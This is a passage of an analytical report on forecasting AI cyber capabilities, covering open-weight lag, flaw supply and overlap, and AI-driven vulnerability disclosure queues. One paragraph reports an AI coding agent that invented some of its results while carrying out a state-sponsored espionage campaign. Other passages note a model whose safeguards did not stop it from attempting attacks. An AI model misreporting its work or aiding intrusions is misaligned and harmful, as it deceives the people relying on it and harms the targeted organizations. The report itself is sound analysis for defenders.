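Since early 2025, the best scores on this index have risen along a roughly straight line. Epoch AI measures how unusual a new model is by comparing its release date with the date when the line would have reached the model's score. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026 with a score the trend would have reached around November, which put it about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

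These intervals overlap, but two facts suggest that the difference between the models is real. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models already scored close to the maximum, so the stronger model could not score much higher.

The index mostly measures exploitation, and only one of its benchmarks is explicitly about defense, so a model that is seven months ahead on the index may not be seven months ahead at finding flaws. One jump also isn't enough to establish the future rate. Mythos 5, which followed in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so a forecaster who expected the pace of the April jump to continue would at first have predicted too much progress. If growth continued at the old rate from the new level, models would stay about seven months ahead of the old trend,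 a much smaller change than a permanently shorter doubling time.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor the use of their strongest models, block suspicious requests and ban users. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Defenders can therefore use the best closed models to repair software before open-weight models catch up.

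AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding an earlier closed model with similar results. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. Those models were four and almost seven months older, respectively. For most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months, which happens to equal its estimate of how long time horizons have taken to double since 2024. At that rate, the best open-weight model has about half the time horizon of the best closed one.

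A lag of 4 to 7 months can still leave a large gap in what models can do. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the most capable closed models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
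| ExploitBench flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The two findings are compatible because a lag in months shows when closed models were at a given level, and closed models improved unusually fast in April 2026. In December 2025, seven months before Kimi K3's release, no publicly known model could reliably exploit a hardened browser engine either. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jump.

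The lag also varies by ability. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, and Kimi K3 completed it once in July, about three months later. No open-weight model had run code in a browser engine by July, so that lag was at least three months. Partial scores can hide this difference, since Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, without completing any exploits.

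These comparisons used closed models with their safeguards off, so the table overstates how much help ordinary users get from those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Open-weight models can also be far cheaper. At list prices, one full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the cost of one Opus 4.6 run. The extra runs help only if failures are partly random, because repeating a run is useless if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

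Attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that publicly available agents had made complex hacking tasks accessible to anyone who could install Claude Code. Both novices and fairly technical people had failed at some of those tasks with the chatbots of 2025. The open-weight lag measures how long defenders have before attackers can remove a model's safeguards, but some capable attackers will arrive sooner.

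### How forecasts of ability fared

A forecast can be wrong about the direction of a change or about its timing. In 2016, DARPA hoped that automation would soon end attackers' advantage. That looks wrong about direction, but it will have been wrong only about timing if defenders eventually gain the upper hand, as the National Academies think possible.

Expectations about models' abilities have mostly been right about the direction of progress but have underestimated its speed. AISI's November 2025 estimate implied that horizons would become 2.8 times longer in a year. Its estimate three months later implied 5.9 times, and the next models exceeded that too. AISI said that its curve was not a prediction, but anyone planning defenses would have been tempted to use it as one. When progress is speeding up, a single doubling time fitted to the whole period gives forecasts that are too low, because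 it averages slow early years with fast recent ones.

Peters's estimate from June 2025 went wrong in a different way. A six-minute horizon that doubles every five months grows to about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus then measured more than three hours. The two studies found similar doubling times, so the tenfold error must come mostly from the horizon's measured level. Lyptus had better human times and different tests, and Peters had already suspected that times from elite competitors made the horizons look too short. Peters also wrote that the horizon could reach a full week in a little over five years, but a five-month doubling time gets there in about three and a half years if a week means 40 hours of work.

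A test that every model fails gives no warning that models are improving. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, so the success rate on them stayed at zero until then. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. Easier tasks showed progress sooner. AISI dates the first success on apprentice-level tasks, which are meant for someone with under a year of experience, to 2023. Forecasters therefore need tasks at many levels of difficulty, so that some are always neither impossible nor trivial for current models.

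Official assessments also went out of date quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarizes findings that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on March 30, 2026. Over 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt, though none had finished it. The NCSC added that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eight days later, and AISI soon found that the model could complete a whole simulated attack. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

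Woodward and Rogoyski treat such tests as evidence of where capabilities are heading, not of their limits. That is the right way to read the March findings, which described the direction of progress well but were a poor guide to what models would still be unable to do by summer.

Even the people who build the tests have underestimated the pace of progress. AISI spent five months on the Zero Energy range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected it to last much longer. Constantin reports that the models solved it the first time AISI tried them.

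Warnings can also come late. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) covers a June 2026 joint statement by the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies were right that assumptions about risk can become outdated within months. But Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic had already detected a largely autonomous espionage campaign in September 2025. A state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organizations, delegating an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work to it. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the agent's results because it invented some of them.

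### Forecasts of CVE records

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecasts how many CVE records will appear each year. Its forecast for 2025 had an average error of 7.48%, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast*. FIRST (2026) predicted a median of about 59,000 records for 2026. The upper end of its 90% interval was nearly 118,000, because FIRST thought the count was more likely to fall far above the median than equally far below it.

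Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, compared FIRST's forecast with the first four months of the year and reported that the actual count was 46% above it, with 20,293 new records against a forecast of 13,873. But the forecast Gamblin used has a full-year total of 43,757, which is not FIRST's published median of 59,427 and is even below the 50,000 that FIRST expected the total to pass. Gamblin's monthly figures put about 32% of the year's records in the first four months. Applying that share to FIRST's median gives about 18,800 records, so the actual count was about 8% above FIRST's forecast.

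*Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (2026), from Taiwan's digital ministry (MODA), reports that FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 in June. Gamblin had independently projected 65,632 by extending the daily counts. Both projections assume that the publication patterns of early 2026 broadly continue. A total of 100,000 would be about 50% above the June forecast but still inside the interval from February. The wide interval was therefore a safer basis for planning than either central estimate, but its upper end is double the median, so it gives a security team little help in deciding how many people to hire.

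FIRST was right that the number of records would rise, but the early growth came largely from changes in cataloging. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, published 4,313 records in the first four months of 2026, up from 785 a year earlier. It was assigning CVE numbers to many flaws already listed in its own database. VulnCheck, a company that numbers flaws no other organization has claimed, went from 26 records to 837. FIRST cited this 3,119% increase, along with AI-assisted discovery, among its reasons for the June revision.

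More records also need not mean many more dangerous flaws. Gamblin counts a record as needing prompt action if attackers are known to have exploited the flaw or if a standard scoring system puts the chance that they soon will above 10%. Only 0.6% of the records Gamblin expects from GitHub for the rest of the year would qualify. However, the scoring system is based on past attacks, so it could underrate flaws that attackers used to ignore because exploiting them took too much expert work.

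AI discoveries made up less than 1% of all records through April. That share is a poor measure of how many flaws models had found, because the dates in the catalog are publication dates, as Epoch AI points out. Mozilla published 176 records in those four months, fewer than the 271 vulnerabilities it fixed in Firefox 150 alone, so many flaws must have shared a record, received none, or received one later. By early May, VulnCheck had linked 40 records from 2026 to Anthropic's researchers. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic had counted 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source projects.

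## Supply and overlap: whether flaws run out and whether both sides find the same ones

Supply means the flaws left to find, plus those that new code adds. The number of flaws found so far is a poor guide to how many remain. Overlap is the share of one side's vulnerabilities that the other side also finds. It depends heavily on supply, because two searchers will often find the same flaws when the supply is small.

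Suppose attackers and defenders each find five flaws at random in the same program, and the defenders repair theirs.

| Flaws in the program | Expected number both sides find | Expected number attackers keep |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 4.975 |

The defenders do the same amount of work in each row, but that work removes half of the flaws the attackers find in the smallest program and almost none in the largest. In general, if defenders find and repair a share *d* of all the flaws and the two searches are independent, attackers keep a share 1 − *d* of what they find. Repairing a flaw that no attacker has found or would find protects nobody, and the patch may do harm by revealing the flaw.

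An overlap figure also depends on whose flaws are in the denominator. If attackers hold 10 flaws, defenders report 1,000, and 5 are on both lists, defenders have found half of the attackers' flaws, while attackers have found 0.5% of the defenders'.

### Rescorla's doubt

In 2004 Eric Rescorla asked whether a researcher who finds a flaw should report it at all. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, the answer depends on *p*, the chance that an attacker would rediscover the flaw if the researcher kept quiet. Reporting a flaw leads to some attacks, because many users install the patch late. Call the cost of these attacks C<sub>pub</sub>. If the researcher keeps quiet and an attacker rediscovers the flaw, users suffer a period of secret attacks, which cost C<sub>priv</sub>, and then the public attacks as well. Reporting therefore lowers the expected harm only if

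*p* × (C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) > C<sub>pub</sub>.

If *p* is 10%, the secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones. Rescorla thought this was unlikely, because someone would notice a large number of secret attacks.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla looked for signs that the supply of flaws was shrinking. If researchers draw flaws at random from a limited supply, they should find fewer as time goes on. Using a US government database as it stood in May 2003, he found no significant decline in discoveries for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Even an analysis that ignored a known bias toward finding a decline implied that finding half of the flaws would take about 2.8 years. Rescorla concluded that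 the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would make the supply practically infinite and *p* close to zero.

This does not show that the supply was infinite. The four programs had only 39 to 111 recorded flaws each, so a slow decline would have been hard to detect. The rate of discovery could also have stayed steady while the supply shrank if more people were searching, and Rescorla had no separate measure of search effort.

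The assumption that people find flaws in random order is also doubtful. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange about *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, he tended to find the same bugs that other people were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. If some flaws are much easier to find than others, researchers will keep finding the same easy ones even when the total supply is huge. *p* could then be high for those flaws even if the number of discoveries did not visibly decline.

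### The decline in OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, looked for the same decline in OpenBSD. They chose it because its developers had long made security a priority, so if OpenBSD showed no decline, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. Rescorla's database sometimes omitted old versions that contained a flaw, which made the flaw look newer than it was. Ozment and Schechter instead used OpenBSD's change history to determine when each flaw had entered the code.

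Between May 1998 and November 2005, people reported 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, and 87 of these had been in the code from the start of the study. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only one fitted the data acceptably. It implied that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end of the study, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

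The supply of old flaws was therefore running down, but slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of them. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline from a smaller data set, but afterwards added a note that the decline had started later and been slower. Ozment and Schechter could not measure effort either, so the fall in reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 must have been in the code for most of the study, which is consistent with their estimate that dozens of flaws remained unfound.

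The other 53 vulnerabilities came from code that OpenBSD's developers added or changed during the study. So while people found 87 old flaws, developers added at least 53 new ones, and probably more, since there had been less time to search the newer code. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. This suggests the improvement came mainly from cleaning up old code.

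### Sparse or dense

Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, asked whether software flaws are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, every repair improves security, even if a hostile government already knows about the flaw. Schneier thought they were plentiful, which would mean that different governments seldom find the same ones. The security analyst Dan Geer had proposed that the US government buy all the vulnerabilities on the market and have them fixed, which makes sense only if they are sparse. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes Geer as believing that they are sparse enough, but concludes that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered flaws.

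These views are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes between a single program and all software. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues that flaws in a particular program, such as Chrome, are sparse enough that people can secure it by searching very thoroughly. But the world has an enormous amount of code, and it changes fast. Geer later accepted, based on the OpenBSD study, that stable code under stable oversight can become free of flaws over time, and he blamed much of the remaining difficulty on rapid change. Forecasters should therefore estimate the supply of flaws separately for each program, since the total for all software could grow while the most important programs become much safer.

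### How often two parties found the same flaw

Overlap matters to governments because an intelligence agency that discovers a flaw can report it or keep it for spying, and keeping it is riskier if someone else is likely to find it. In 2017, two research teams published widely different estimates of that likelihood.

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) examines 207 exploits, and the flaws they used, that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. RAND used the group as a proxy for a government's hackers. Other people independently found and made public a median of 0.87% of the group's flaws in a 90-day period and 5.7% in a year, and a total of 40% over all 14 years. Flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming public, although a quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years and a quarter more than 9.5.

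The average life and the yearly overlap are hard to reconcile. If every flaw had the same chance of becoming public each year, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% of the collection became public annually, more than twice the 5.7% that RAND reported. One likely reason for the gap is that the group kept adding flaws, and those it added late in a year had little time to become public before the count. Another is that the 5.7% is a median, which isn't affected by how high the overlap was in the worst years.

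*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports to software makers instead. At least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of the 2,679 vulnerabilities it studied, nearly all of which were of high or critical severity. The rate was 21.9% for Android, 14.0% for Firefox, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, which had only two duplicates among 57 flaws. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) explains that these figures correct a first version, which wrongly included duplicates generated by Google's own testing machines and repeat reports from the same person.

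The two studies differ most over short periods.

| Data | Overlap within three months | Overlap within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Private collection (Ablon) | 0.87% | 5.7% |
| Chrome (Herr and colleagues) | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android (Herr and colleagues) | 20.2% | 21.9% |

Much of the gap probably comes from the kinds of flaws they studied. The private group collected flaws that skilled people had thought worth exploiting, while the flaws that people report to software makers include many that are easier to find. Data that Herr and colleagues got from Bugcrowd, which runs reward programs for finding flaws, are consistent with this. Bugcrowd received duplicate reports for 16.9% of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% of those at the next two levels.

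The studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted a duplicate when any two independent parties found the same flaw, including an outside researcher and Google's own fuzzers. They argue that the fuzzers' finds should count because attackers can use the same fuzzers. RAND counted a flaw only if it was in one private collection and then became publicly known.

The two studies also differ in how long they could count rediscoveries. Once a software maker publishes a patch, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so duplicate reports stop. That is probably why the rates for Chrome and Android hardly rise after three months, and why they leave out some later rediscoveries. Others are missing because of poor records. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. RAND could keep counting rediscoveries for years because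 the private group's flaws had no patch.

RAND's study is more useful for a forecast about attackers and defenders because it measured how much of a secret collection of flaws public research exposes. But it had data from only one group, and others in the business had a different impression. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, said the average flaw lasts closer to one year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that a flaw becoming public is different from a hostile government finding it in secret, which is what most worries critics of secrecy.

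A leak of tools from the US National Security Agency offered a rare look at a real attacker's collection. According to Herr and colleagues, other people had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak, and the software maker had patched it. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because nobody outside the agency knows how large the full collection was.

### Moving from sparse to dense search

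All of these estimates date from before language models could search code. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin, who also worked on Epoch AI's assessment of Mythos Preview, argues that overlap used to be low because skilled labor was scarce. Attackers and defenders could each examine only a small part of the world's code, so they seldom examined the same part, which Chauvin calls sparse sampling. Fuzzing was also limited because it takes a lot of work to set up and still reaches very little of the code in many important projects. Models need much less preparation, so defenders could search nearly all important code, which Chauvin calls dense sampling.

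Suppose a program has 400 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 5% of them independently. Each side finds 20, and on average only one flaw is found by both, which leaves attackers with 19 that defenders have not found. If defenders instead find 75% of the flaws, attackers who find 20 can expect to have only five that defenders missed.

Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws there as Mythos Preview did. Chauvin's reasons are that nobody had searched most of this code for vulnerabilities before and that severe flaws are often simple to spot once someone reads the right lines. But Chauvin also thinks it reasonable to expect each generation of models to keep finding more elaborate flaws.

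The guess still leaves many flaws to find. If the nearly 3,900 severe flaws that Anthropic projected from its open-source scan were 70–80% of the total, about 1,000 to 1,700 would remain. More would remain if earlier tools had found a large part of the 70–80%.

A second, independent search of the original, unrepaired code could test the guess. If the first search found 75% of the severe flaws in a program, about 15 of every 20 severe flaws found by the second should already be on the first list. If both searches tend to find the same easy flaws, the first will look more complete than it was.

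### Later finds in curl and Firefox

The curl library is the best-known case of Mythos Preview searching code that other AI tools had already scanned, and the model found only one minor flaw there. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools had, and Epoch AI inferred that those tools had already found everything in curl that the model could have found.

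That could mean curl had almost no flaws left, or only that it had few this model could find. Later discoveries favor the second explanation. Fort reports that AISLE searched curl after Mythos Preview and received CVE records for six flaws the model had missed, including the oldest ever found in curl. He also says AISLE found new flaws in FreeBSD after Mythos Preview had searched it. Fort has an obvious interest in the comparison, but CVE records are public.

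If all six flaws were in the code when Mythos Preview searched it, the model found one of at least seven, or at most 14%. This doesn't refute Chauvin's guess, which covers only severe flaws and counts those that earlier tools found. Even if all six were severe, they would make up at most 30% of all severe flaws as long as earlier searches had found at least 14. But a forecaster would have been wrong to conclude from the model's low yield that curl was nearly free of flaws.

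Firefox is a similar case with a much larger yield. Mythos Preview helped find hundreds of vulnerabilities in it after Claude Opus 4.6 had searched it, so the first search had not come close to exhausting the supply.

A more informative test would be to run each new model on the same version of the same programs with the same budget, and count the confirmed severe flaws that earlier models missed. If Chauvin is right, these counts should fall even as models improve.

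### Duplicate finds in 2026

Overlap should rise if both sides use similar models. Chauvin expects attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same model to find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders. When Anthropic ran one model repeatedly, the runs tended to find the same bugs, which supports this expectation.

Some evidence also suggests that different organizations find the same flaws. OpenAI reported that its Codex Security tool had independently identified the faulty code patterns behind four of six vulnerabilities later fixed in dnsmasq, a program that many small networks rely on. That overlap is far higher than the 2017 estimates would suggest, but six flaws in one program are a tiny sample, and OpenAI chose the example.

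The result of Rescorla's calculation depends heavily on overlap. With a 10% chance of rediscovery, reporting a flaw was justified only if secret attacks did over nine times as much damage as public ones. With a two-thirds chance, as in the dnsmasq example, they need to do only half as much. The case for reporting is therefore stronger now than in 2004, at least for flaws that widely available models can find.

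### Why the supply may last

Some flaws are hard to see by reading code. Chauvin's examples are the use of memory after a program has released it, errors that depend on the exact timing of two operations, and, with the least certainty, weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. If better models find many such flaws, Mythos Preview will have found less than 70–80% of the total.

The supply of useful flaws can also grow without any change to the code. Herr and Schneier note that a bug nobody can use today may become critical when circumstances change. Ablon, who made recommendations for both sides, advised attackers to return regularly to flaws they had thought were unexploitable. As models get better at exploitation, defenders will have to fix flaws they could once safely ignore.

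New code replaces some of the flaws that defenders remove. Suppose developers add 10 flaws to a program each month, and defenders find and repair 5% of its flaws each month. The number of flaws will settle at 200, because 5% of 200 is 10. If better tools raise the share repaired each month to 20%, the number will settle at 50. But if the developers then use AI to write four times as much code, with the same number of flaws per line, the number will climb back to 200.

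More code does not always bring proportionally more flaws. Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between the amount of new code in a version of OpenBSD and the number of flaws reported in it, although they could compare only eight versions. The versions had between zero and 33 reported flaws per million lines of new or altered code. The version with the highest rate had added security features, which may have attracted more people to search it for flaws.

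Chauvin expects developers to scan new code with AI before they release it, so that it ships with few flaws. This could work for AI-written code too, as long as developers run the scans and the scanning model doesn't miss the same mistakes the writing model makes. Scanning before release would also mean fewer patches that reveal flaws to attackers.

Attackers can also avoid overlap by searching where defenders have not. Chauvin points out that they already do this with fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz reports which parts of a program it reaches, so attackers can concentrate on the rest. Suppose the world's software is split into two halves with the same number of flaws, and defenders repair 75% of the flaws in one half and none in the other. Attackers who search everywhere at random will still be able to use 62.5% of the flaws they find, but attackers who search only the neglected half will be able to use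 all of them.

Attackers can't always choose which software to attack, though. Someone who wants to read the messages on a particular phone needs a flaw in something that phone runs. Dense searching should therefore protect people best when all the software they depend on is actively maintained, and least when they rely on old or obscure programs. Ablon recommended that defenders also examine old versions that are still heavily used, such as those in industrial control systems.

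## Disclosure capacity: how many reports can be checked and fixed

Even if defenders search nearly all important code, as Chauvin thinks they could, users are safer only once somebody fixes the flaws. Disclosure capacity depends on six stages: confirming the flaw, writing a report, sending it, acknowledging it, fixing the flaw and cataloging it. The slowest stage limits how many flaws get fixed, so speeding up an earlier stage only increases the backlog at the slowest one.

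Suppose the maintainer of Larkpix can handle 10 reports a month. If 11 arrive each month, the backlog grows by one a month without limit. Delays get long even before that point, because reports come in bursts and some take much more work than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, which assumes random arrivals and random handling times, the average time from a report's arrival to its completion is

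1 / (μ − λ),

where μ is the number of reports the maintainer can handle in a month and λ is the number that arrive.

| Reports arriving per month | Average time to finish one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days |
| 8 | 15 days |
| 9 | 1 month |
| 9.5 | 2 months |
| 10 or more | grows without limit |

For a maintainer who already receives nine reports a month, one extra report every two months doubles the wait.

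### Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, which tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software, is the most detailed public record of such a queue. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* and match the snapshot Coopersmith (2026) quoted to a security mailing list at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

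| Stage | May 22 | November 2 | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviews by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Findings judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledgments | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The number of reports without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At about three patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them all, even if Anthropic sent no more. However, some of those reports won't need a patch.

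Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck, but findings also pile up after review. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates of known bugs, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many that it knows are real. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 reports, 63% of all those they received, without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

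The share of reports that maintainers acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%, partly because some of the November reports were only days old.

The two snapshots are not fully comparable because the November update stopped counting many reports that duplicated other Anthropic findings and some that Anthropic had withdrawn, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Maintainers still had to deal with those reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings. If Anthropic sent all of these duplicates, maintainers received about 31 reports a day, not 21.

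The most useful fact for a forecaster may be that the pace of repair changed little. The dashboard showed 421 patches in early September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). That works out to three or four patches a day in both the earlier and later periods, even though Anthropic's models added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws in the later one.

### Why there are so few known patches

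In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were early in their 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer explains much, because by November every report in the May total was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. Software makers took 90 days or less to fix about 85% of the flaws that Project Zero reported, though many of those reports went to large companies with paid security staff.

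Anthropic also enforced its deadline less strictly than Project Zero did. When it announced its new timetable in November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had left some high- and critical-severity flaws unpublished past 90 days, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. An unenforced deadline puts less pressure on maintainers, though publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws might have been worse.

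The true number of repairs is higher than 629, because the dashboard counts only patches that Anthropic knows about and that came after its report. Garrity found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Nobody has published an estimate of how many silent fixes Anthropic misses. If it missed half of all repairs, the true total would still be only about a quarter of the number of reports.

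There are 629 known patches for the 5,087 candidates Anthropic reported to maintainers, a low rate of 12%. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, gives a much lower figure. It compared the 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger with all 37,966 candidates and called the result a staggering failure. That comparison is less fair because it includes 32,879 candidates that Anthropic had never sent to a maintainer. The ledger also keeps most details of a finding secret until its disclosure window closes, which may explain part of the gap between 217 and 629.

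Some of the distrust comes from this secrecy. In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. The ledger partly addresses the second objection. For each finding, it lists a hash, a short code computed from the full description. When Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but not that the finding was a real vulnerability.

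### Which findings are real and which are serious

Outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, up from 90.8% in May. VulnCheck asks how this rate could rise while Anthropic was marking more than 1,600 findings as duplicates and withdrawing 419 in all. One reason is that Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic concedes that the firms can be wrong and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slower one.

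The curl library shows how much the share of valid reports depends on the definition of "valid". In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that sends maintainers findings without human review, emailed curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se) that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the change suggested in the remaining report would have created the flaw it described.

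So 91% of the reports described a real problem, close to Anthropic's rate, but only 11% described a vulnerability. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as one. The scanner had also rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so the batch is weak evidence about more serious findings. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) has better data on those. Professional testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid.

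Maintainers often rate findings as less serious than Claude does. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. Maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory, so this comparison probably leaves out most of the findings they dismissed. VulnCheck also reports that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. That doesn't show the flaws were harmless, because flaws are reported so that they can be fixed before anyone exploits them.

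A few findings are serious enough to justify reading many trivial ones. In September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg calls it one of curl's worst in a long time, although a successful attack would need an unlikely combination of conditions. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and scheduled its next release two weeks earlier than planned. The fix came out 29 days after the report, so even curl's most urgent fix of the year would have met Anthropic's new 30-day limit by only one day.

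### The strain on maintainers

At first, the main problem was bad reports. According to the software company Pinggy, the share of curl's vulnerability reports that were real fell from about 15% to under 5% as people submitted text from AI models. Curl stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026, after nearly seven years. ITPro quotes Stenberg as saying he wanted to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports. In March HackerOne, which runs reward programs, paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty.

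The workload then got worse as the reports improved. daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure* (2026) calls this "high quality chaos". A maintainer can close a false report but has to fix a real bug, even if it is trivial. Stenberg says that invented reports had practically disappeared by spring 2026, and that large numbers of accurate ones are much harder to deal with. Curl had published 57 vulnerabilities in its first few years of assigning its own CVE numbers, and its October release alone fixed 22.

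Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg writes that the maintainers felt relief within days and returned to work they had neglected. He knows of no attack that resulted, though he says it is too early to be sure. Paying customers kept their support during the break, but no company bought a support contract because of it. Stenberg concludes that commercial users weren't worried. The lack of new contracts also suggests that refusing reports for a month does little to make companies pay for maintenance.

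Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. The maintainers hope that outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes. Over 90% of curl's submissions in recent years were rated below high severity, so most reports will no longer be handled privately. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have somewhat longer to use these flaws before a corrected release, but argues that the flaws are minor. The policy is reasonable for an exhausted team, but it is riskier now that models can combine minor flaws into serious attacks.

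Other projects are in a similar position. Anthropic says that some maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to design patches. A small group of volunteers and paid developers handles security reports for PHP, the programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a team member reads every report and tries to reproduce it before the team decides anything.

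### The strain on catalogs

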